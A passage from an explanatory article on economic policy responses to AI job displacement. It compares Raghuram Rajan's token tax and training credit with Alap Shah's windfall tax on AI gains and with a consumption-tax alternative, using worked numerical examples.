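Rajan would pair the tax with a credit for companies that train their workers. A company could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, even at another company. If the credit were worth $9,000 and she lost her job after two years, the company would receive $6,000. The credit would reward training that is useful at other companies, which employers usually have little reason to pay for. It would also give them a reason to train the people least likely to lose their jobs. Rajan suggests governments could let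 companies use the credit only to reduce their token tax, so companies that used no AI would get nothing.

He considers employers' attitudes more important than either measure. With Luigi Zingales and Pietro Ramella, he found that around 20 percent of chief executives of large American companies wrote to shareholders in 2008 that they cared about developing employees. By 2023, the share had risen to 44 percent. He concedes that these statements may be "cheap talk".

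Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse'* (2026) quotes Rajan's "science fiction" remark alongside his August tax proposal, as if he had just said it. The remark is not in his August column and matches his February interview. It is still compatible with the proposal, because someone who expects a slow transition can reasonably want a low tax that rises over time, and would have more time to get it right.

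### Taxing the use of AI or the gains from it

Alap Shah, the memo's co-author, had called for an AI tax six months before Rajan. On 24 February he told Bloomberg that governments should consider taxing "incremental or windfall gains" from AI, because rising unemployment would otherwise reduce consumer spending. His aim is close to that of the imaginary bills in the memo, which would pass some of the AI industry's income on to households. Rajan mainly wants to stop the tax system from favouring machines over people, and to raise revenue.

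In the earlier example, AI does $100 worth of work at a running cost of $10. If a dominant provider charges $90, it makes a windfall of $80. A 25 percent tax on that windfall raises $20, while a 5 percent tax on what customers pay for tokens raises only $4.50. If competition brings the price down to $10, there is no windfall to tax, but the token tax still raises 50 cents. Shah's tax therefore suits a future with a few dominant companies, while Rajan's can raise money in that future or a competitive one.

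Shah's version would require identifying excess profits, which Rajan described in March as difficult. Tokens, or payments for them, are easier to count, but a token tax would also fall on uses that help workers. In Rajan's own example of a good use, a nurse practitioner can treat more illnesses with the help of medical AI, and her clinic would have to pay the tax. In the competitive future, AI companies would have no spare profit to cover the tax, so they would pass it on to customers, reversing a little of the fall in prices that makes that future better.

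Objections to this kind of tax were common before Rajan proposed his. The IMF's workshop had advised against blunt "robot taxes", and PYMNTS reports similar criticism of taxes on computing. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, attributes the proposals to panic and quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who said such taxes had gone from "very select circles" to the mainstream within months.

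Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest taxing consumption instead if AI displaces human labour. The tax on a product would be the same whether a person or a machine made it, so it wouldn't favour machines, and the government wouldn't have to identify windfalls or count tokens. But people without jobs would pay the tax too, so the government would have to return some of the money to them.
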